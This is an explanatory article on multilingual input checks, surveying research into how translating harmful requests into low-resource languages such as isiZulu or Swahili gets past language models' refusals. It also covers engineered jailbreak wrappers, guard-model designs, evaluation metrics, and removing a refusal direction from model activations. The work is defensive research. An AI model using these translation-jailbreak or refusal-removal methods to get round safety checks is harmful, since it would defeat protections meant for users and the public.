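# Multilingual input validation against jailbreaks in low-resource languages

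## Low-resource languages, refusals and checks on the prompt

Multilingual input validation checks prompts in any language before a language model answers them. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but they do most of that training in English, and the refusals hold less well in low-resource languages, which offer little text to learn from. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) showed the need for a separate check in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They tried each of a set of harmful requests in four low-resource languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4 gave usable answers to 79% of the requests in at least one of them, compared with under 1% in English.

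An input check reads the user's prompt before it reaches the target model, the model that would answer it. The check then passes the prompt on, blocks it or sends it elsewhere. Often the check is a guard model, a small language model used only to label text as safe or unsafe.

### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language has little text available for training, however many people speak it. Bengali has some 285 million native speakers, yet *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes it as low-resource. The paper sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for most large models. Languages with a share above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. The organisation behind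 the archive, also called Common Crawl, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English.

The bottom category covers a very wide range of shares. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) uses the same 0.1% cutoff and gives shares of 0.0095% for Afrikaans and Kiswahili (Swahili), 0.0011% for isiZulu and 0.0007% for isiXhosa. The isiXhosa share would have to grow about 140-fold to reach the cutoff.

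Other researchers define low-resource differently. Yong and colleagues use an older taxonomy based on both labelled data (text annotated for a task) and raw text. Under it, about 94% of the world's languages, with around 1.2 billion speakers, are low-resource, but Bengali moves up to mid-resource. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe a safety classifier they trained on 13 languages, including Swahili, all of which they call high-resource.

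| Language | Deng and colleagues | Yong and colleagues | Bansal and Mishra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | low | not tested | high (training language) |
| Tamil | low | not tested | high (training language) |
| Thai | medium | medium | low |
| Hindi | medium | high | high (training language) |
| Arabic | medium | high | high (training language) |

Researchers outside AI safety also disagree about what counts as a low-resource language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviews 150 papers on such languages and finds no settled definition. The most common criterion was a lack of data, though the papers differed on which kind: labelled text, digitised text or text online. Other criteria included missing software tools, a shortage of native speakers or linguists, and a language's absence from schools and government. The claim that an input check "works in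 low-resource languages" therefore means little without the names of the languages. A good result in Thai is weak evidence about isiXhosa, which has less than a hundredth of Thai's share of the web archive.

### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

In pre-training, a model learns from text in many languages at once and picks up most of its abilities, including some skill in languages that nobody specifically taught it. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces part of that human judgement with a written set of principles. Developers also fine-tune models on examples of safe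 behaviour, and they employ red teams to try to provoke harmful answers so that weaknesses can be fixed before release. After reviewing 50 studies, Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that what a model learns about safety in English does not carry over reliably to other languages.

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to help, often in one apologetic sentence, but other answers can also be safe. A model that refused every request in Hausa would be safe in that language but useless to its speakers. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports progress both in responding safely to unsafe requests and in refusing fewer harmless ones.

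A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to fulfil a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks use role-play, invented characters or instructions that forbid the model to apologise, but translating the request can be enough. If a model refuses a request in English but fulfils it in isiZulu, the isiZulu version is a jailbreak, even if its writer didn't intend it as one.

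### The speaker and the attacker

Deng and colleagues distinguish "unintentional" from "intentional" cases. In an unintentional case, someone writes to a model in their own language and happens to encounter weaker safeguards. In an intentional case, someone who could have written in English chooses another language because the safeguards are weaker there.

Accidental and deliberate jailbreaks are hard to tell apart in test data. To imitate the accidental case, Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate harmful English prompts and sent the translations to the model with nothing added. For the deliberate case, they attached a ready-made English jailbreak text to the same prompts. Yong and colleagues also sent translated requests with nothing added, but they used machine translation and treated the result as an attack. The same kind of input therefore represents an innocent speaker in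 one study and an attacker in the other. Neither set is much evidence of what ordinary speakers of these languages type, since both began as English prompts written to test a model.

An attacker does not need to know a low-resource language to write a jailbreak in it. In 2023, Google's translation service charged two US cents per thousand characters and covered 77 low-resource languages by Yong and colleagues' count, so an attacker could try one language after another until a prompt got through. The text that reaches an input check is therefore likely to be machine-translated, with the errors typical of machine translation. Newer models resist this better, and Marx and Dunaiski found that a single translated prompt now mostly fails, which gives attackers a reason to combine translation with other methods.

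Ordinary speakers write differently, with slang, local references and often two languages in one sentence. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that this mixing, called code-switching, is a normal way to communicate in African settings. A check that treated it as a sign of attack would burden the people whom the safeguards already serve worst. Speakers can also be harmed without making a harmful request. The same review reports that a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for humans. If the person had asked an innocent question, a check on the prompt would not have prevented that answer.

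### The path of a prompt through a deployed system

When someone asks a chatbot in isiZulu for help with a fraud, the prompt first goes through an input check. The check scores how harmful the prompt looks and flags it if the score is above a threshold.

Designers get to that score in three main ways:

- **Translate then classify.** The system turns the prompt into English and gives the translation to a safety classifier, as in the three-part design (language detection, translation, safety evaluation) that Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built for 132 languages.
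- **Classify directly.** A multilingual guard model reads the isiZulu text as it stands and labels it safe or unsafe, which is how CREST works.
- **Compare meaning.** The system converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close it lies to the embeddings of known harmful requests, as Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, do with a fixed list of 13,811 English prompts.

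Operators handle flagged prompts differently. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, the sender gets an error message and no answer, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models. Most of the requests they stop can go to a less capable model instead, while a few kinds get no answer. In biology, for example, Anthropic sends flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 5, a capable model with less knowledge of the dangerous parts of the subject. Rerouting does less harm than refusal when a prompt is flagged by mistake, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer, though perhaps a poorer one.

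If the check passes the isiZulu prompt, the target model may still refuse it, and the user may see the same result as if the check had blocked it. Anthropic explains in the developer guide for Fable that a classifier block and the model's own refusal are both returned with the label "refusal", and that a further field identifies the classifier responsible. Researchers who test a commercial product from outside may therefore measure the check and the model together without knowing which one stopped a prompt.

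The output check comes next and examines the answer. Microsoft also runs the answer through classification models, and if the answer is streamed, the service stops at the point where they detect harmful content. An output check can use the prompt as context. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's models one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses classifiers that evaluate the answer together with its prompt, in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate one that needs more compute. Since the first stage only escalates exchanges and never refuses them, the system can tolerate fairly frequent errors at that stage.

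Operators also have to decide what happens when the check breaks down. If Azure's filter is offline or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and records an error that the developer has to look for.

### Measuring a check

In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 harmless. Its input check catches 800 of the harmful prompts, or 80% (its recall). It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the harmless prompts, or 1% (its false-positive rate).

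The check has now raised 10,790 flags, of which 800 are correct, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 7%. The false-positive rate is only 1%, but harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so false flags far outnumber correct ones.

Suppose a second language supplies another million prompts with the same mix, and the check performs a little worse on them. It still catches 800 harmful prompts but flags 5% of the harmless ones.

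| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught (of 1,000) | 800 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| F1 on the million prompts | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| F1 on a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts | 0.88 | 0.86 |

F1 combines recall and precision in one number, their harmonic mean:

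F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall pulls it down. The last two rows of the table describe the same check with the same error rates. On a test set that is half harmful, as is common, the two languages look nearly equal. In live traffic, a speaker of the second language is five times as likely to have an innocent prompt flagged, and fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. F1 scores from balanced benchmarks are useful for ranking classifiers, but they are a poor guide to how many users a classifier will wrongly stop.

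Averages over all traffic can also hide the problem. If one in a hundred harmless prompts were in the second language, the service's overall false-positive rate would be 1.04%, and an engineer monitoring that rate would see nothing wrong.

The operator can raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but usually lowers recall. AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the check scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose, and two checks with the same AUC can differ widely at a strict setting. Alanova and colleagues therefore also report recall with the false-positive rate held to 1% or less. Even 1% is high by the standards of some live systems. In tests on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers of Sharma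 and colleagues raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which would mean 500 flags per million against the 10,790 in the example, though its targets were much narrower: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer, so it measures the whole system and not just the check on the prompt. In low-resource languages, many answers are irrelevant or garbled, and researchers commonly put these in a third category, separate from harmful answers and refusals. Yong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer engages with the harmful request, and they treat a model's statement that it does not understand the language as a refusal.

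The attack success rate also depends on which prompts are counted in the denominator. Suppose the target model in the example, left unprotected, would answer 300 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, an attack success rate of 30%. The check stops 800. If the model answers the remaining 200 at the same rate, it gives 60 harmful answers. The attack success rate is then 6% over all harmful prompts, but still 30% over the 200 that passed the check. Alanova and colleagues calculate their filtered rate in this second way, and they warn that it can rise even while the number of successful attacks falls.

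## How often models refuse in low-resource languages

In 2023, GPT-4 refused 99% of harmful requests in English but only 17% of the same requests in isiZulu. In later studies, the gap between languages varied by model. Small open-weight models still answer many more harmful requests in languages such as Bengali and Telugu than in English. Some commercial models show almost no difference, and others are least safe in English.

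### The first measurements

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages. They sent these to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English, and classified each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or being unclear. The table gives their results for English and the four low-resource languages.

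| Language of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The well-known figure of 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages, so it applies to an attacker who can try them all. For someone who speaks only Guarani, the rate was 16%. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, the pooled rate would have been 84%. The real figure is close to that, so rather different sets of requests succeeded in the four languages.

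The usual comparison of 79% with 1% exaggerates the contrast, because the 79% pools attempts in several languages while English had only one attempt per request. Pooled in the same way, four high-resource languages gave 11% and four medium-resource languages gave 22%. Of the individual languages in those two groups, Bengali had the highest rate (13.3%), followed by Thai (10.4%), while Italian had a lower rate (0.6%) than English.

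GPT-4 refused fewer than one in twenty requests in Hmong, but it gave harmful answers to only 29%. Most of its other responses were useless. It named the language, translated the request into English, repeated phrases until the text made no sense, or misread a word, for example taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. A model that understands a language badly can therefore refuse few requests and still give fairly few harmful answers.

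The researchers did not grade how accurate or detailed the harmful answers were, but they noticed that a popular English role-play jailbreak, which worked on 56% of the requests, produced more detailed and sophisticated instructions than the translated requests did. The share of requests that gave an attacker usable instructions may well have been lower than 79%.

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a test set of 315 requests in each of ten languages. When they sent the requests with nothing added, harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. When they attached an English jailbreak text, the rate of unsafe answers reached 80.9% for ChatGPT and 40.7% for GPT-4. MultiJail has since become a standard test, and most later disputes about low-resource languages involve it.

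### Plain requests and engineered jailbreaks

By 2025, simple translation had largely stopped working as a jailbreak on some commercial models. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and two sizes each of the open models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.8% of the AdvBench instructions in Bengali, compared with 13% for GPT-4 in 2023, although the two teams graded answers differently.

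Besides AdvBench, the researchers used 200 requests from HarmBench, a more varied set. They sent each request plainly and then inside two engineered jailbreaks. One restates the request in formal logic notation. The other, which its designers had tuned on GPT-4o, surrounds the request with rules that make a refusal hard to phrase.

The next table shows the share of HarmBench requests that got an unsafe answer. The "low" columns show the average rate for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

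| Model | Plain, English | Plain, low | Logic, English | Logic, low | Rules, English | Rules, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.8% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 15.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 36.3% | 80.0% | 27.2% | 99.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 30.2% | 59.5% | 38.5% | 99.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 49.7% | 74.0% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 71.2% |
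| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 40.2% | 66.5% | 43.2% | 47.5% | 84.8% |

For plain requests, all four open models are still less safe in low-resource languages than in English, but this gap has nearly vanished for the two commercial models. Under the logic jailbreak, the open models become much less safe in English than in the low-resource languages. This reversal depends on the model, although Atil and colleagues describe it as the general trend under jailbreaks. With the rule-based jailbreak, the larger Llama model and both commercial models were still less safe in the low-resource languages, often by a wide margin.

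In the clearest case, Sonnet 4's unsafe rate for plain requests was 6% in both English and Swahili, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that the model was equally safe in both languages. With the rule-based jailbreak added, the rate fell to zero in English but rose to 47.5% in Swahili. In the English conversations, the model usually identified the jailbreak and refused.

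Poor language skills probably explain some of the open models' apparent safety under jailbreaks. The smaller Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of plain requests in Telugu but only 19% when requests were written in logical notation, most likely because it could not follow the more complicated instructions in Telugu. The researchers reported only the share of unsafe answers and set invalid ones aside, so a garbled reply lowers the measured risk just as a refusal does.

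They also tested two defences. The first was a prompt-based version of Self-Guard, a method in which the model labels its own answer as harmful or harmless. The second was a small classifier that works from an embedding of the finished answer. They also tried giving the classifier extra information, such as the original question or scores for emotion and sentiment. The classifier was good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, but the defences' performance varied by language and model. Both defences act on the answer, so they would supplement an input check rather than replace it.

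In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found much the same split between plain and engineered requests in Korean. Korean is not a low-resource language, but the study tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its 1,235 tasks concern threats to national security and public safety. Lee, Maurya and colleagues wrote 496 of these, took the other 739 from an earlier English test set called FORTRESS, and had native speakers translate them. They graded each answer against up to seven yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3 for severity. A refusal scores 0 and an answer that meets every criterion scores 100. The score measures how much dangerous help an answer gives, which is more informative than whether it stays on topic.

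The models gave less dangerous help in Korean than in English. When Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak tactics and sent the bare requests, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models became riskier in Korean than in English. The researchers conclude that part of the apparent safety in Korean came from the jailbreaks, which were written for English and worked less well in translation.

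### A formula that separates the causes

An unsafe answer in Swahili can have several causes. The model may be weak on safety in every language or only in Swahili. The request may be hard to recognise as harmful in any language, or the translator may have changed its meaning. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to try to separate these causes. Examiners use this method to estimate both pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from one set of exam results. Here the models are the pupils, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

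The team ran MultiJail on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested most models at four settings that control how random the answers are, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for about 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 graded them. Most of the models were small, fast versions such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results are weaker evidence about the companies' most capable models.

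The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | configuration | how safely the configuration responds in general |
| δ | configuration and language | how much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) it is in this language than in English |
| β | prompt | how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English |
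| γ | language | difficulty that the language adds to every prompt |
| τ | prompt and language | further difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language |
| α | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a configuration has θ = 2, and a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0. In English, where δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition, the probability of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt and another 0.5 to this prompt in particular, the probability falls to σ(1), or 73%. If the configuration is also weaker in Swahili, with δ = −0.5, it falls to 62%.

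The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because a language that makes every prompt harder looks the same as many prompts that each got harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved almost identically in all ten languages and held τ close to zero for them. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pulls τ towards zero unless the data provide good evidence for a larger value.

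The full formula predicted held-out responses with an AUC of 0.94. Removing τ lowered the AUC to 0.89, so prompts differ in ways that a per-language average misses. After accounting for each language's overall effect, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Most of the largest gaps were for requests about concrete acts such as theft, with smaller gaps for abstract subjects such as discrimination.

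Translation quality had little effect on τ on average. It explained about 1% of the variation in τ, and ratings by native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali were almost unrelated to it. But a few bad translations produced some of the most extreme values. The prompt with the highest τ is about how to hot-wire a car, which the Bengali version turns into a question about warming a car up. Another Bengali translation replaces illegal drugs with medicine. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked, although MultiJail's translators were also native speakers.

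### Models that are least safe in English

English had the highest rate of unsafe responses among the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. Those 22 included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of Anthropic's five. Grok had by far the largest difference. Across its configurations, 22% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. With reasoning mode off, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI's models mostly followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

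The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because configurations of the same model behave very similarly. Counting each model once, at its standard setting, shows the reversal in 6 out of 16, a similar proportion from far fewer independent cases. English was also the least safe language in the pooled data, but Grok supplied more than a quarter of the configurations and had unusually high rates, so a different selection of models could have changed that result.

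Zhang and colleagues checked whether misunderstood prompts could explain Grok's results in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They used a second model to find replies that showed a failure to understand the language, which made up 2.2% of cases overall and about 4% in Javanese. Removing these replies changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained clearly the least safe.

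The researchers repeated the test with XSafety, a different set of prompts. Again, 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight from OpenAI had joined it. This is good evidence that the reversal is not limited to MultiJail, but also that being least safe in English is not a fixed property of a model. The researchers have no explanation for the mechanism, but they suggest that companies may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety.

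Responses in low-resource languages were also less predictable. When a model answered the same prompt ten times, it switched between safe and unsafe answers more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. Yong et al. and Atil et al. both turned off the models' randomness to make their results repeatable, but live services usually run models with some randomness, and an attacker can resend the same prompt until it works.

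### Translation as an attack in 78 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, far more than the earlier studies. Its main measure is the bypass rate, which is the share of prompts handled safely in English that get an unsafe answer in another language. For example, if a model answers 80 out of 100 harmful requests safely in English, and 24 of those 80 get an unsafe answer in Hausa, its bypass rate for Hausa is 30%. The other 20 requests do not count because the model already answered them unsafely in English.

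The ten models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Part of a bypass rate can be due to chance, so it doesn't directly measure the difference in safety between English and other languages. If a model gave unsafe answers to 20% of requests in every language, with chance alone deciding which ones, then 20% of the requests it handled safely in English would get an unsafe answer in Hausa. Its bypass rate would be 20% even though it was equally safe in both languages. A second run in English would show how much of a bypass rate is due to chance.

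Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026). The company offers multilingual safety evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is large. Its earlier web article, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025), appears to describe the same study. The prompts came from five existing sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and MultiJail. Commercial software translated them, people checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader judged the answers. The study's total of about 210,000 answers works out at roughly 266 prompts per model and language, some of them harmless.

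The article also compares the share of unsafe answers in English and in the low-resource languages. These differences are smaller than the bypass rates. In the most affected models, the share was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages. In another group, it was less than 6 points higher because those models were already unsafe in English.

Bypass rates were highest in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all ten models. Welo Data put the odds of an unsafe answer 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Niger-Congo includes isiZulu, Swahili and Yoruba. If 20% of answers in a low-resource Indo-European language were unsafe, about 29–32% would be unsafe in a language from the other two families. The company attributed the pattern to unequal amounts of training data.

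Migone is more cautious in the later paper. The languages with the highest bypass rates also tended to be those where translation failed, so bad translation could partly explain their ranking. A badly translated prompt can lose the words that would have triggered a refusal, and its answer is harder to grade. The variation between models is more convincing because it remained statistically significant after every control Migone applied.

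The paper also gives a good reason to distrust model rankings. Migone calculated the bypass rates with three different rules for restricting the comparison to prompts that were safe in English. All three rules estimate the same quantity from the same answers, yet nine of the ten models changed rank. A model that is safe on nearly every English prompt keeps the hardest prompts in its calculation, and it can fail them after translation. A weaker model's calculation excludes those prompts because it already failed them in English. The rule determines how much this difference affects the ranking.

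### Why the studies disagree

Four studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and their results look incompatible. In Atil and colleagues' test, 6% of its answers to HarmBench requests were unsafe in English and 54% in Bengali. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also used HarmBench, but reports no unsafe answers in English and 10.7% in Bengali. Those unsafe answers came mainly from a part of HarmBench that Atil and colleagues did not use, in which requests come with background text. A small guard model graded the answers, while Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o. The test also had only 75 requests in each language, so the result of zero in English is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

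The third study, *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), counted refusals directly using XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. The Llama model refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Turkish has far more text online than Bengali, so the amount of available text does not predict how languages rank by refusal rate, even within a single model.

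In the fourth study, some models seemed safer in a low-resource language than in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Attack success rates were lower in Yoruba than in English by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 35 points for Aya 101, another open model. The paper attributes this to poor comprehension. Aya 101 scored only 0.28 on the paper's measure of Yoruba comprehension. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent of the six, with an attack success rate that differed from its English rate by 7 points in Yoruba and 1 point in Pidgin.

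A small model can therefore look safe in Yoruba because it doesn't understand the prompts, but this does not explain Grok's results in Bengali. Readers can distinguish the two cases if a study reports refusals, harmful answers and unintelligible answers separately, but not from a low attack success rate alone. Any protection that comes from poor understanding may disappear as soon as the next version of the model learns the language better.

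Whether translating the same prompts out of English makes a model more or less safe can depend on the model tested. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested open models in 59 languages. On HarmBench, the attack success rate for Olmo rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation. The two Apertus models also became less safe in nearly every language. Llama, however, was most vulnerable in English, contrary to the results for Llama 3.1 8B in three of the four studies above.

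Nearly all the recent studies use a language model as the grader, and the choice of model can shift the results by several points. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the unsafe rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. That change is as large as many of the differences between languages in commercial models. Agreement among their three graders was also weakest in Javanese, one of the languages with the least training text. Atil and colleagues had native speakers check samples of the grading, but had not found a speaker for Swahili.

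Grading problems also occur in higher-resource languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with partner governments in which people and automated graders judged answers in ten languages. Their judgments differed most in Japanese and Telugu, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers.

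The studies' findings on translation are easier to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found that translation hardly mattered in MultiJail, which used native translators for nine languages besides English. Migone used translation software for 78 languages, many of which have much less text for training a translation system. Translation errors could therefore be negligible in MultiJail but a serious problem in Migone's study.

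The prompts also make refusal rates harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 English MultiJail prompts look, and it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses this question is scored as safe, although a sensible person would want it to answer. Prompts written for English speakers, such as a request for someone's US social security number, can also be less relevant in other countries.

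Few of the studies report how often models refuse harmless requests, though this rate can differ between languages as much as the refusal rate for unsafe requests. In the XSTest study, Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe requests about equally often in English and eleven other languages, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13% and 23.7% in the other languages.

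## Why refusals weaken outside English

A model may answer a harmful request in Amharic because its safety training included no Amharic. It may also fail to detect that the request is harmful, or detect the harm and answer anyway. The most direct evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can inspect their internal workings. These models often detect harm in requests written in low-resource languages, but the internal signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

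### Too little safety training in other languages

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call one cause of jailbreaks "mismatched generalisation". Pre-training uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. If a prompt relies on one of those abilities, the model can follow the instruction but hasn't learned to refuse it. The paper's examples include translation into other languages. Wei and colleagues add that larger models could make the problem worse unless developers extend safety training to match the models' wider abilities.

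Refusals may weaken outside English because safety training data is mostly English. This would fit GPT-4's behaviour in 2023, when it followed many instructions in isiZulu but refused few harmful ones. The evidence about the data is indirect, because developers publish little about which languages it includes. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between research on English and research on other languages. Even languages with plenty of text received very little attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving safety, also found that English dominates.

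Missing safety data does not seem to be the whole problem, because adding it has helped little in low-resource languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated a public set of human judgements about model answers into several languages and trained a model on the translations. Training in high-resource languages made harmful answers rarer, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. Poor translations may be part of the reason. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that uneven pre-training is also a cause, which would mean that models learn too little of these languages in pre-training for safety training to work well. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language may be another cause, since their review says it can weaken refusals even if all the new data is harmless.

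Mismatched generalisation doesn't explain every case, such as Grok producing more unsafe answers in English than in Bengali. It also describes how a model was trained but doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model when it receives a harmful prompt in Amharic.

### Looking for harmfulness inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it failed to detect the harm in a prompt or detected it and answered anyway. They therefore examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes the prompt. They usually take the activation at the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word), because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

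To find the harmfulness direction, they average the activations of many harmful prompts (μ_H) and of many harmless ones (μ_N), and take the difference:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The direction v points from the average harmless prompt towards the average harmful one. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. A prompt x with activation h(x) then has a harmfulness score of

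s(x) = h(x) · v

This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose the average harmful prompt has the activation (5, 5) and the average harmless prompt has (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt then scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and the average harmless prompt scores 2.

Researchers can also change the activations while the model is running. They remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, which sets the score to zero, and add it by replacing h with h + λv, which raises the score by λ. If a model stops refusing harmful prompts when the direction is removed and refuses more of them when it is added, the direction helps cause refusals. Both changes require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

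### Harmful prompts that score too low

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) used this method to test whether models miss the harm or fail to act on it. The study covered three open models in 23 languages, sorted by resource level using the same Common Crawl cutoffs as Deng and colleagues. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, machine-translated from English. The table shows how often the models refused.

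| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Refusal rates varied widely between languages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals there were not a useful sign of harm. In Yoruba it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts, but also 39.8% of harmless ones. Llama refused only 57% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, compared with higher rates in six of the seven medium-resource languages.

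The automatic grader, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so nonsense replies probably account for some of the drop in refusals in low-resource languages. Human annotators checked 600 of its decisions and agreed with 92.5% of them. In most of its errors, the grader labeled a reply a refusal when the annotators did not. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, also warns that poor writing can look like a refusal.

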